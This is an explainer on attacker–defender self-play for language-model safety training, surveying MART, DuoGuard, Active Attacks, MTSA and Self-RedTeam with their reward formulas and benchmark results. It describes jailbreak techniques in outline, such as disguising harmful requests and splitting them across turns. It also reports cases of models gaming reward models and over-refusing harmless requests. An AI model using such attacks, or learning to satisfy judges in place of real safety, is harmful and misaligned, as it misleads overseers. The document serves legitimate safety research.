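# Attacker–defender self-play for the safety training of language models

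## Safety training, red-teaming and the two-player idea

Attacker–defender self-play is a method of safety training for language models. One model, the attacker, learns to write prompts that make another model, the defender, misbehave. The defender learns to respond to those prompts safely and usefully. Each trains against the current version of the other, and in some systems a single model plays both roles. In 2023, researchers trained the two sides in alternating rounds. Versions that update both sides continuously followed in 2025, and by 2026 OpenAI was using the approach in production.

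Most of the machinery comes from ordinary safety training. Self-play changes where the difficult prompts come from.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining on a large body of text gives it knowledge and fluency, but no policy about which requests to answer. Developers add that policy by fine-tuning, or further training on narrower material.

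The simplest kind of safety training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a response they want (a refusal if the prompt is harmful), and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, the training minimises −log π(y|x), averaged over the collection. This method requires a good response for every prompt, and the training data includes no examples of bad responses.

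Reinforcement learning needs a score instead of an example answer. The model, called the policy, writes its own response, and a reward function scores it. Training then makes responses that score above average more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a separate network that developers train on people's judgements of which responses are better.

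Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It works from pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and, as Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, describe it, treats alignment as a classification problem. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

where π_ref is the model as it stood before this training and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model.

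That comparison with the starting model matters in reinforcement learning too. A reward only approximates what developers want, and a policy that optimises it hard enough will often find text that scores well and is otherwise worthless. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy then maximises

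E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with r the reward. A large β holds the model close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase the score.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) lists RLHF and DPO among the usual methods of safety training and notes that such training often gives a model a "refusal mechanism", by which it identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Attackers target this mechanism.

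### Attacks, and how to count them

Red-teaming is the search for prompts that make a model behave harmfully. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help that its safety training should prevent. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) treats jailbreaking as the harder form of red-teaming, because the attacker starts with a harmful request that the model already refuses and rewrites it until the model complies. A static red-team set is a collection of attack prompts that does not change as the defender learns.

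The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that produce the harmful behaviour. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, for N attack prompts x₁ to x_N aimed at a behaviour y,

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the target model's response and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Lower is safer. The formula looks firmer than it is, since both the response and the classifier depend on the experimenter's settings. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the response alone could change the ASR by up to 30%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent responses. ASR figures from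 different papers are therefore hard to compare.

A model can also reach a low ASR by refusing everything, but it would then be harmless and useless, as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest*. Their opening example is a Llama 2 chat model that mistook a question about where to buy a can of coke for a request for drugs. Refusing harmless requests, often because they look like harmful ones, is called over-refusal. Benign compliance is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, so higher is better.

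Models that make fewer errors of one kind tend to make more of the other. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting harmless ones. Training data can directly cause this trade-off. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a 7-billion-parameter model whose safety examples were all harmful prompts complied with only 0.2% of disguised harmful requests, but refused 54.4% of similarly disguised harmless ones. Adding harmless examples raised the first figure to only 1.7% and cut the second to 1.6%. This result explains why many self-play methods have the attacker disguise both harmful and harmless requests.

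### From image classifiers to language models that attack

Adversarial training began with image classifiers. In the 2010s researchers found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. The remedy was to compute, at each training step, the small change that did the most damage to the current classifier, and then to train on the altered picture with its correct label. In symbols, the weights θ minimise a loss L that the perturbation δ maximises:

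min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This is already structured like a two-player game. It works on images because pixel values vary continuously, so calculus can be used to find the most damaging way to change them.

Gradients are harder to use on text because tokens are discrete. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) also note in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that the criterion for a successful attack on a language model is usually not differentiable. Search methods exist, but they need a lot of computation. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that one well-known gradient-based method takes about 15 hours on a single A100 chip to produce 30 candidate attacks on one request. Few developers could run that inside a training loop. Mazeika and colleagues describe an early experiment in adversarial training on text that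 used a static set of harmful prompts instead.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write attacks on another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A smaller classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. Without special training, the attacker produced half a million questions from a one-line instruction to list questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's output as the reward and a KL penalty to keep the questions varied. At the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of the questions drew offensive replies.

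But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well, so the attacker kept doing it. This narrowing to a few patterns is called mode collapse. Beutel and colleagues attribute it to the attacker overfitting to the reward during training and repeating nearly identical successful attacks. With a somewhat stronger penalty, Perez and colleagues got questions about as hard and as varied as those of paid human adversaries, but with a lower success rate.

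The chatbot stayed fixed while the attacker learned, which limits what the attacker finds. Exploiting a weakness that nobody repairs keeps earning reward, so the attacker has little incentive to look for another. The results also go out of date. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) observe in *MART* that a model's vulnerabilities may shift as its capabilities develop. An attacker trained against an older version may therefore miss weaknesses in the current one.

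Fixed attack sets have the opposite fault, because the attacks don't change as the defender improves. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. About 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time against the ChatGPT release of November 2023. But changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Whatever OpenAI had done to block the known wordings did not extend far beyond them.

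The two-player idea is to let both sides move.

### One round of the game

A round starts from a seed prompt, a plain request that the attacker must rewrite. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a harmful seed requesting a program that deletes government files and a harmless counterpart requesting one that reads public government files.

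The attacker rewrites each seed. It tries to make the harmful request for the destructive program less conspicuous, perhaps by placing it in an innocent-looking setting, and to make the harmless request look suspicious. Both rewrites should be faithful, meaning that the harmful request stays harmful and the harmless one stays harmless. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and responds.

A judge, usually another language model or a classifier, then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The refusal label is needed because a correct answer to a harmless prompt and a mistaken refusal are both harmless, so a judge that looked only for harm could not tell them apart. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question of how to kill a Python process, a routine computing task.

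The labels become rewards. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the defender gains an amount h for a harmless response and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains an amount f for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses f for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the same sums with the sign reversed. With h and f both set to 1 for illustration, the main outcomes are:

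| Rewritten prompt | Defender's response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the deleting program | Refuses | +2 | −2 |
| Asks for the deleting program | Writes it | −2 | +2 |
| Asks for the deleting program | Gives safe, related information without refusing | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for the reading program | Writes it | +2 | −2 |
| Asks for the reading program | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

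These numbers determine how cautious the defender should become. Suppose it cannot tell which twin a rewritten prompt came from and assigns probability p to the harmful one. Refusing scores 2p on average and complying scores 2 − 4p, so refusing is better whenever p exceeds one third. For other weights the threshold is f/(h + 2f). A larger h lowers it and makes the defender refuse more readily, so choosing the weights is also a decision about over-refusal.

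The attacker can get a reward of +2 for a harmful prompt but will rarely get more than 0 for a harmless one, so it would gain by turning harmless seeds into harmful requests. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues give the attacker an extra reward when the judge's label for the rewritten prompt matches the seed's, and a penalty when it does not.

Reinforcement learning then makes each role's higher-scoring texts more probable and its lower-scoring texts less probable. In the next round, the attacker plays against a defender that has already adjusted to the attacker's last successful attacks.

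### The benchmarks

Papers on self-play report their results on much the same tests.

- HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve images, with a classifier to decide whether an attack succeeded.
- WildGuardTest is the test set of Rao and colleagues, with 5,299 human-labelled items that cover both plain and disguised prompts.
- WildJailbreak, which accompanies *WildTeaming at Scale*, has 262,000 training examples and a separate test set of 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 250 disguised harmless ones. Liu and colleagues also take their training seeds from it, so it is a less independent test of their method than the others.
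- DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", consists of jailbreak prompts from the collection of Shen and colleagues. The name comes from prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules.
- StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues, has 313 forbidden prompts. Its own scoring gives a refusal zero and grades any other response on how specific and convincing it is.
- XSTest, from Röttger and colleagues, pairs 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones with 200 harmful contrasts. Cui and colleagues reported in 2024 that strong models already answered nearly all of the harmless prompts, which limits what a high score can prove.
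- OR-Bench, from Cui and colleagues, has 80,000 harmless prompts that models are liable to refuse, about 1,000 especially hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts as a check. Liu and colleagues use only the toxic ones, so their OR-Bench figure measures refusal of harmful requests, despite the benchmark's name.
- AlpacaEval tests general usefulness. A language model compares a system's answers with those of a reference model and reports how often the system wins. Such judges favour long answers, so version 2 uses a statistical correction for length, which *RainbowPO* (2024) credits with raising the benchmark's correlation with a large public ranking of chatbots from 0.93 to 0.98.

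### Where the methods differ

The methods differ most visibly in when they update the models. Ge and colleagues work in rounds, collecting a batch of attacks and retraining both models before the next round, whereas Liu and colleagues update the models online, on fresh attacks at every training step. Rounds are simpler to run and inspect, but within a round each model trains against an outdated version of its opponent.

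Developers must also decide whether to train one model or two. In shared-model self-play, the same weights are used for both roles. This saves memory, and when the model defends, it may be able to draw on what it has learned about attacking. Using separate models avoids training the same weights towards opposed goals.

Designers must also decide whether the two rewards should be exact opposites. If they are, the game is zero-sum and a body of mathematical theory applies to it. But a zero-sum attacker gains from any failure of the defender, including failures that teach the defender nothing useful.

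Every design also depends on its judge, because both players learn whatever the judge rewards. Even the three people who labelled each WildGuardTest item reached only moderate agreement on whether a response was harmful (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Automated judges vary far more. When Souly and colleagues compared several with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the HarmBench classifier overrated attacks by 0.01 on average, while a simple search for refusal phrases overrated them by 0.48. An attacker trained with the phrase search as its judge would be rewarded for eliciting useless responses.

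## Training attacker and defender in alternating rounds

In 2023 developers of chat models still relied on people to write most of their attack prompts. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta used more than 350 red-teamers, who produced 14 batches of prompts over several months. Ge and colleagues, most of them also at Meta, built MART (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming) to reduce that labour. They had a language model write the batches instead and retrained it after each one.

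### How a round of MART worked

The attacker and defender started as the same model, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 3,850 ordinary instruction examples. The researchers also wrote about 2,400 harmful prompts by hand, without responses, and labelled each with a topic and a style of attack. They used about 1,700 of these as training seeds and the rest as a test set.

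The attacker first learned to imitate. Ge and colleagues paired seeds that shared a topic and a style, showed the attacker one of each pair and trained it to write the other. It could then take a harmful prompt and produce similar ones. Each round went as follows:

1. The attacker received prompts that had worked in the previous round (in the first round, the seeds) and wrote new prompts like them.
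2. The defender answered the new prompts.
3. Two reward models from the Llama 2 project scored every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. If the safety score was low, the prompt counted as a successful attack. The attacker's training set gained a pair, with the old prompt as input and the new one as output.
5. If the answer scored above 0.8 for safety and above 0.4 for helpfulness, the prompt and answer joined the defender's training set.
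6. The researchers fine-tuned both models on their new data and started again.

There was no reinforcement learning in this. Both models learned by supervised fine-tuning on text that the reward models had selected.

The helpfulness threshold kept bare refusals out of the defender's data. In one example, a user asked for an insulting tweet, and the model rebuked the user and declined to write it. The response scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so it failed. In another, a user asked what people who wanted to skip their taxes might ask an accountant. The model explained that skipping taxes is illegal and listed questions about legal savings. This response passed, with scores of 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness.

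Under the selection rule, a successful attack produced no training example when the defender gave one answer per prompt, because that answer was unsafe. The defender therefore learned directly only from attacks it had already withstood. Successful attacks affected its training indirectly, through the similar prompts the attacker wrote in the next round.

When good answers were scarce, Ge and colleagues supplemented them in two ways. In the first round, they also collected answers that the defender gave after a preamble warning it about unsafe requests, a technique called context distillation. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt and kept one that passed both thresholds.

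### What four rounds achieved

The table gives the percentage of responses that the safety reward model scored as unsafe.

| Prompts | Before MART | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own test set | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Red-teaming prompts from Anthropic | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| Fresh prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

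The result usually quoted for MART is an 84.7% fall in the violation rate on the researchers' own test set. But the reward model that measured the fall had also selected the training data. Human raters saw a smaller improvement on the same prompts, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The reward model was stricter than the human raters before training and more lenient afterwards, which would be expected if the defender had partly learned to satisfy the reward model. The human raters also found a much lower violation rate, 4.2%, for Llama 2-Chat 70B, which had undergone extensive manual red-teaming.

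Helpfulness fell by only 3–4% between the first and fourth rounds on 480 everyday questions and barely changed on AlpacaEval, although Ge and colleagues had added no further helpfulness data. But the scores again came from a reward model, and the people who wrote the everyday questions had instructions to avoid anything adversarial, so these results are weak evidence about over-refusal.

The researchers stopped after four rounds because only about 10% of the attacker's prompts still worked, which didn't give them enough data for a fifth. They suggested adding human red-teamers or other attack methods. The defender may still have had many weaknesses, because an attacker that learns from its last successes will mostly try prompts close to those.

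### Opponents that no longer exist

In the second round, the defender failed on 10.1% of the fixed test prompts and on 31.9% of the attacker's new prompts. Its failure rate against the current attacker was therefore about three times what the fixed test showed.

Part of the difficulty is that each model trains against the previous version of the opponent it will face. Call the models in round i attacker Aᵢ and defender Dᵢ. The prompts that beat Dᵢ become training data for the next attacker, Aᵢ₊₁, while Dᵢ's good answers to Aᵢ become training data for the next defender, Dᵢ₊₁. Then Aᵢ₊₁ plays Dᵢ₊₁, and neither has trained against the other. The more training a round contains, the more the new opponent will differ from the old one.

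Training in alternating rounds can waste the effort spent optimising attacks. Ge and colleagues also tried attaching nonsensical strings, optimised by a gradient-based search to make models comply, to harmful prompts. These strings drew the most harmful responses of any method in the first round, but lost much of their effect after one update of the defender.

A model can also become too specialised. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, trained an attacker against a fixed defender and a defender against a fixed attacker. They then paired each with opponents from their own method, which trains groups of models on both sides. Scores above zero in the table mean the defender's responses were harmful on average.

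| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against a fixed defender | The same fixed defender | +10.02 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | From the group method | −6.90 |
| Fixed | Trained against that fixed attacker | −9.65 |
| From the group method | Trained against a fixed attacker | +7.43 |

Both specialists easily beat the opponent they had trained against but lost to the unfamiliar one. This is an extreme case of lag, since their opponents never changed during training. The stronger models differed in two ways, because they trained against several opponents and those opponents changed. The comparison therefore can't show how much lag alone weakens a method like MART, which updates its opponents every round.

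The attacker and defender can also cycle through old strategies. A defender that learns to block a new attack may forget how to block an old one, which the attacker can then rediscover. Each side keeps improving against its latest opponent without becoming stronger overall, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ma and colleagues found that the spread of scores between their models grew and then shrank during training, which they interpret as a sign that the game has such cycles, especially among models of intermediate strength.

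Liu and colleagues reduced the lag by updating both roles at every training step. Other researchers kept the alternating rounds but changed what carries over from one round to the next.

### Keeping old attackers and old attacks

Ma and colleagues' solution is to keep every model they train. Their Red Teaming Game starts with one attacker and one defender, each with 3 billion parameters. In each iteration, they freeze the defenders and use reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against defenders drawn from the collection. They train a new defender the same way against the attackers.

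The researchers then add the new attacker and the new defender to their respective collections. They play every attacker against every defender and use the results to calculate how often each side should use each of its models. Those frequencies determine which opponents appear in the next iteration, so a new defender cannot safely forget the methods of older attackers that remain useful.

Each game is a three-turn conversation. The opening prompt comes from a human-written dataset, and the attacker writes the next two prompts. A toxicity model scores the defender's responses. The attacker's reward is this score plus a bonus for variety, and the defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's.

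To track progress, Ma and colleagues use a quantity called exploitability. If σ is the mixture of models that one side uses, σ₋ the mixture on the other side, and U the average payoff to the first side, then

exploitability = Σ over both sides of [ max over σ′ of U(σ′, σ₋) − U(σ, σ₋) ]

The researchers estimated the most each side could gain by changing its mixture while the other side's mixture stayed fixed. The sum of these two gains, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. However, the researchers have to find the best alternative by training, so a low value may partly reflect the limits of their search.

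The success rate of the human-written opening prompts fell from 52% to 1%. The final attackers still succeeded in the later turns about 10% of the time against the final defenders. Training had raised the attackers' success rate against the original defender from 40% to 70%.

The attackers also worked against models that were not part of the self-play. By the third turn, an attacker from the twelfth iteration succeeded 56% of the time against Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, compared with 24% for one trained against a fixed defender. Against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, the rates were 13% and 3%.

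This approach takes a lot of compute because the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models. The defenders also still learned to open with a stock phrase about being an AI language model and then decline, because the toxicity model rewarded this. When the researchers tried to filter out such refusals with a list of phrases, the defenders learned many other ways to refuse.

Keeping old attacks takes fewer resources than keeping old attackers. DuoGuard, the system in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), keeps old attacks to train a different kind of defender, a 0.5-billion-parameter classifier that labels the text passing between users and a chat model as safe or harmful. The attacker is an 8-billion-parameter model without the usual safety training. It takes a labelled seed text and writes a new one in English,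 French, German or Spanish that should have the same label.

If y is the correct label and x̃ the new text, the attacker's reward is

r = −log p(y | x̃)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The reward grows as the classifier becomes more confidently wrong. In practice, the attacker writes eight versions of each seed, and the researchers train it by DPO to prefer the versions that fooled the classifier over those that didn't.

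Deng and colleagues also add texts that fooled the classifier to its training set and keep them there. After each round they retrain the classifier from scratch on everything collected so far, so that learning from the latest attacks does not erase what it learned from earlier ones. The training set includes harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flagged, so retraining guards against both missed attacks and false alarms.

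To check that each new text still fits its label, the researchers have an untrained copy of the attacker rate it for harm from 1 to 5. They discard versions of harmless seeds that score above 2 and versions of harmful seeds that score below 3.

DuoGuard reached an average F1 score of 74.9 on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags.) It was also faster, taking 16 milliseconds per text to Llama Guard 3's 59. But it did worse than the larger model on XSTest, scoring 82.3 against 88.4. Some of its biggest leads were on BeaverTails and ToxicChat, whose training portions were among its roughly two million seed texts, so training on similar texts probably helped.

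English made up 81% of the seed data, and the alternating rounds helped most in other languages. German and Spanish scores rose sharply after the first round and had caught up with French by the second.

### Making the attacker start again

Old attacks can be a burden to the attacker, which keeps the habits it learned on one defender when it meets the next.

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, began with a training method, the generative flow network or GFlowNet, that is supposed to prevent mode collapse. Instead of looking for the single best prompt, the attacker learns to produce each prompt x with a probability proportional to

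p_ref(x) · exp( r(x) / β )

where p_ref is the probability under the original model, r is the judge's estimate that the defender's response is harmful, and β controls how strongly reward counts. In principle every effective attack should then turn up at a rate that reflects its reward. In practice the attacker still settled on a few easy weaknesses. In one run it produced variation after variation on how to find somebody's home address.

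Yun and colleagues removed those weaknesses during training. At regular intervals, they took the prompts that had worked so far, instructed the defender to refuse each one, and fine-tuned it on the refusals. They then reset the attacker to its original weights and cleared its memory of past attempts, so nothing it had learned against earlier defenders carried over. The easiest attacks also no longer earned it a reward. Five rounds were enough, since the variety of the attacks stopped growing after that.

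The intermediate defenders serve mainly to make the attacker find new attacks. To train the final defender, the researchers pool the attacks from all rounds and fine-tune on 1,024 prompts, which avoids favouring the last attacker's discoveries.

The experiments used four defenders with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and attacks from six methods. The defenders withstood 39.6% of the attacks before any safety fine-tuning, 91.0% after training on prompts from the ordinary GFlowNet attacker, and 99.7% after training on prompts from Active Attacks.

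Yun and colleagues also tested each method's attacks against defenders trained on the other method's prompts. For the smallest defender, 31.28% of the new method's attacks succeeded after training on GFlowNet prompts, while only 0.07% of GFlowNet attacks succeeded after training on the new method's prompts. The averages across all four defenders were about 28% and 0.2%. The extra fine-tuning added 1 hour and 18 minutes to a run of more than 22 hours.

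These are good reasons to update the defender during the attacker's training, but the near-perfect defence rate is less impressive than it looks, because the defender's safety data consisted only of refusals and a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Some of the "attacks" were also harmless, such as a question about the treatment of choice for tetanus, which the judge had classed as specialised advice.

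The fine-tuned model kept its scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests contain no harmless requests that look harmful. Its training also lacked such requests, which could have caused the same over-refusal as in *WildTeaming at Scale*.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

MART dealt only with single prompts, but a user can split a harmful request across several messages, none of which looks alarming alone. Ma and colleagues trained on conversations but scored each turn separately, which misses responses that are harmless in themselves but make a later harmful response easier to obtain.

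In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) score a response by how the conversation ends. Their attacker is a 7-billion-parameter model that writes a short plan before every message and can take up to five turns. They first trained it on 100 example dialogues, chosen from 400 for variety. Each of the three training rounds then used 600 harmful goals, and 1,000 harmless prompts to keep the defender generally useful.

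For a given point s in a conversation, the defender produces two alternative responses, r and r′. The researchers let both versions of the conversation run to the end, and reward models score the outcomes, R and R′, for safety and helpfulness. The new policy π then minimises

( (1/η) · [ log π(r|s)/π_old(r|s) − log π(r′|s)/π_old(r′|s) ] − [ R − R′ ] )²

where π_old is the defender from the previous round. The first bracket measures how far training has shifted the defender towards r and away from r′. The loss is smallest when that shift matches the difference between the two outcomes, with η setting the scale. If r leads to a much safer ending than r′, the defender becomes much more likely to choose r, even if both looked equally safe at the time. The attacker learns by DPO from conversations scored for harm and variety.

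The final attacker's ASR against Zephyr-7B fell from 74.5% to 42.5%, 30.5% and then 23.5% over the three rounds. Its ASR against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat fell from 50.5% to 24.0%. Guo and colleagues also trained both models with MART, which left the ASR at 48.5% for Zephyr and 36.5% for Llama.

That comparison favours MTSA because the attacks came from its own training run. Two multi-turn attack methods not used in training provide better evidence. Their success rates against Zephyr fell from 57.5% to 19.5% and from 43.5% to 12.5%. Safety on single prompts also improved.

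Zephyr's general usefulness hardly changed after training, as its AlpacaEval score fell only from 78.4 to 77.5. The paper's two results on over-refusal conflict. The text reports a 5.62% rise in wrongly refused prompts, but the main results table shows Zephyr's XSTest score improving from 0.283 to 0.231 (lower is better).

Playing conversations to the end also takes more computation. The researchers estimate that MTSA processes about a fifth more tokens than a method that trains only on the last turn.

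### What rounds offer in return

Alternating rounds make training easier to control. While the opponent is frozen, the task stays the same, so a developer can use standard methods and tell whether the model is improving. Deng and colleagues chose DPO over an online alternative partly for stability, and they retrain their classifier from scratch, also for stability.

Each round also produces a batch of prompts, responses and scores that people can examine before any model learns from it. A reviewer could have removed the tetanus question at that point. Ge and colleagues also used this stage to test their selection rule and found that safety and helpfulness stayed fairly stable when they varied the safety threshold between 0.4 and 0.9. When models update at every step, they have usually learned from a prompt before anyone can read it.

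Alternating rounds also simplify the engineering, because developers need not train two models at once. MART needs software that can generate text, score it and fine-tune a model, and these jobs can run one after another. In Yun and colleagues' system, fine-tuning the defender took 25 gigabytes of GPU memory, a third of what the attacker's training needed.

The saved batches can also be useful for training other models. Yun and colleagues collected attacks against a model with 1.5 billion parameters and used them to fine-tune a Llama model with 70 billion. The Llama model then withstood 99.3% of attacks, compared with 70.5% after training on ordinary GFlowNet prompts. Deng and colleagues used the data from their small classifier to train one three times the size, which had a slightly higher English F1 score of 76.2.

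Alternating rounds can be slow. For DuoGuard, generating one batch takes about 48 hours on hardware comparable to Nvidia's H100 chips, and neither model is trained during that time. Training the attacker takes another 16 hours, using only the mistakes of a classifier that the researchers are about to replace.

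## One model in both roles, trained online

Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues released in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains one model as both attacker and defender, without separate rounds. The model writes a batch of attacks, responds to them and learns from both before it writes the next batch. The attacker and defender in any exchange are the same version of the model, so neither can lag behind the other.

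Because a model that refuses harmful requests makes a poor attacker, the first experiments used an "abliterated" copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a version that has lost its safety training but can still follow instructions. Later experiments added the ordinary Llama model and three Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### Seeds, instructions and private reasoning

The game uses 26,000 seed prompts from WildJailbreak's training data, half of them harmful and half harmless. The attacker disguises half the prompts in each group by rewriting them, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. This mix stops the defender from learning to handle disguised requests at the expense of ordinary ones.

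Each rewritten seed yields two training texts, the attack and the response, while a plain seed yields only a response. A full pass through the seeds therefore produces 39,000 training texts, compared with 26,000 if the defender trained alone.

The two roles differ only in their instructions. When the seed is harmful, the attacker is instructed to write a more complex version that stays on topic and gets past the defender's safeguards, but that a safety classifier will still recognise as harmful.

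The instructions for harmless seeds fit the rewards less well. They tell the attacker to write an innocent prompt that looks like a jailbreak, and that it loses if the defender gives a harmless response. But these seeds are meant to expose mistaken refusals, which are harmless responses. The rewards do favour mistaken refusals over normal answers, but the attacker has to learn this from its scores.

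Both roles write private reasoning before their public text. The software passes on only the public text, and the judge ignores the reasoning, so the defender can think through a harmful request without penalty. Liu and colleagues print one exchange in which the attacker planned to put a general request for exploiting vulnerable people into a specific setting. The resulting prompt barely disguised the request, since it named the fraud. The defender then went through the signs of a scam in its private reasoning.

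The starting model did not reliably use this format, and its format errors took about 25 training steps to fall below 10%. Private reasoning seems worth including, because the abliterated Llama answered 92% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts after self-play with it and only 47% after self-play without it.

### What the rewards favour

The judge is WildGuard, the 7-billion-parameter classifier that accompanies the WildGuardTest benchmark. Let q be 1 if it labels the prompt harmful, a be 1 if it labels the response harmful, and z be 1 if it labels the response a refusal, with each being 0 otherwise. The defender's game reward is

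R_game = h · (1 − 2a) + f · (1 − 2·|q − z|)

As before, h is the amount at stake for avoiding harm, and f is the amount at stake for refusing or answering correctly. The attacker's game reward is −R_game.

Two shaping terms complete the scheme. Each role gains an amount k if its output separates properly into reasoning and public text, and loses k if it doesn't. The attacker also gains or loses v, depending on whether its rewrite keeps the seed's label. The totals are

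R_defender = R_game ± k

R_attacker = −R_game ± k ± v

The game reward is zero-sum, but the total reward is not, because both roles can earn k in the same exchange. The faithfulness term is less strict than the attacker's instructions. It only compares two labels, so an attacker could replace one harmful request with an unrelated harmful request and still earn v.

The paper gives all four amounts as symbols, without the values used in training. Setting h and f to 1 and leaving out the shaping terms shows what the game rewards. The averages below assume equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

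| What the defender does | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| Complies with everything | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Gives safe, related information for harmful prompts and answers harmless ones | 0 | +2 | 1 |
| Refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones | +2 | +2 | 2 |

With other values, refusing everything averages h, complying with everything still averages 0, and refusing only the harmful prompts averages h + f. The incentive to stop refusing harmless prompts therefore comes entirely from f.

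Liu and colleagues describe the refusal term as a way to encourage nuanced responses over blanket refusals, but it does this only for harmless prompts. For harmful prompts it encourages refusal, because a refusal earns 2f more than a deflection, which is a safe and informative answer instead of a flat refusal. Raising f to discourage over-refusal therefore also discourages deflection. A defender that deflected every harmful request and answered every harmless one would score no better than one that refused everything.

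The defender may still be able to decline a request, add useful information, and keep the full reward, because WildGuard may label the whole response a refusal. But the added information earns no extra reward.

### From scores to new weights

At each step, the researchers freeze a copy of the model and use it to write the attacks and responses. An algorithm called Re++ (short for REINFORCE++) then turns the rewards into changes to the weights. It does without a critic, the extra network that many reinforcement-learning methods train to predict rewards. For token t in a text of T tokens, it first computes an advantage,

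A_t = R − β · [ KL(t) + KL(t+1) + … + KL(T) ]

where R is the total reward for that role, KL(i) measures how far the model's predictions for token i have moved from the starting model's, and β is 0.01. All the tokens in a text share one reward. The starting model here is the abliterated Llama, which fell for 99% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, so the penalty pulls the defender back towards an unsafe model. A β this small lets the game rewards outweigh it.

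The algorithm then normalises the advantages:

Â_t = ( A_t − mean ) / ( std + ε₀ )

The mean and standard deviation (std) cover only tokens in the batch that come from the same role, and ε₀ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Liu and colleagues found that treating the roles separately was particularly important for good results.

A small example shows why averaging each role's scores separately might help. Suppose the defender refuses one harmful prompt, for +2, and deflects another, for 0. The attacker scores −2 and 0. If the algorithm pooled all four scores, their mean would be 0, so training would make the attacker's first prompt less probable and do nothing with the second. The mean of the attacker's own scores is −1, so the second prompt counts as a relative success and becomes more probable. An attacker that loses nearly every exchange can therefore still learn which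 of its attempts came closest.

Normalising also removes the overall scale of the rewards. Doubling h, f, k and v together would change little except the relative weight of the KL penalty. What the model learns depends mostly on their ratios, so the missing values matter for judging how strongly the training favours refusals.

Finally, Re++ minimises

L = −E[ min( ρ_t · Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â_t ) ]

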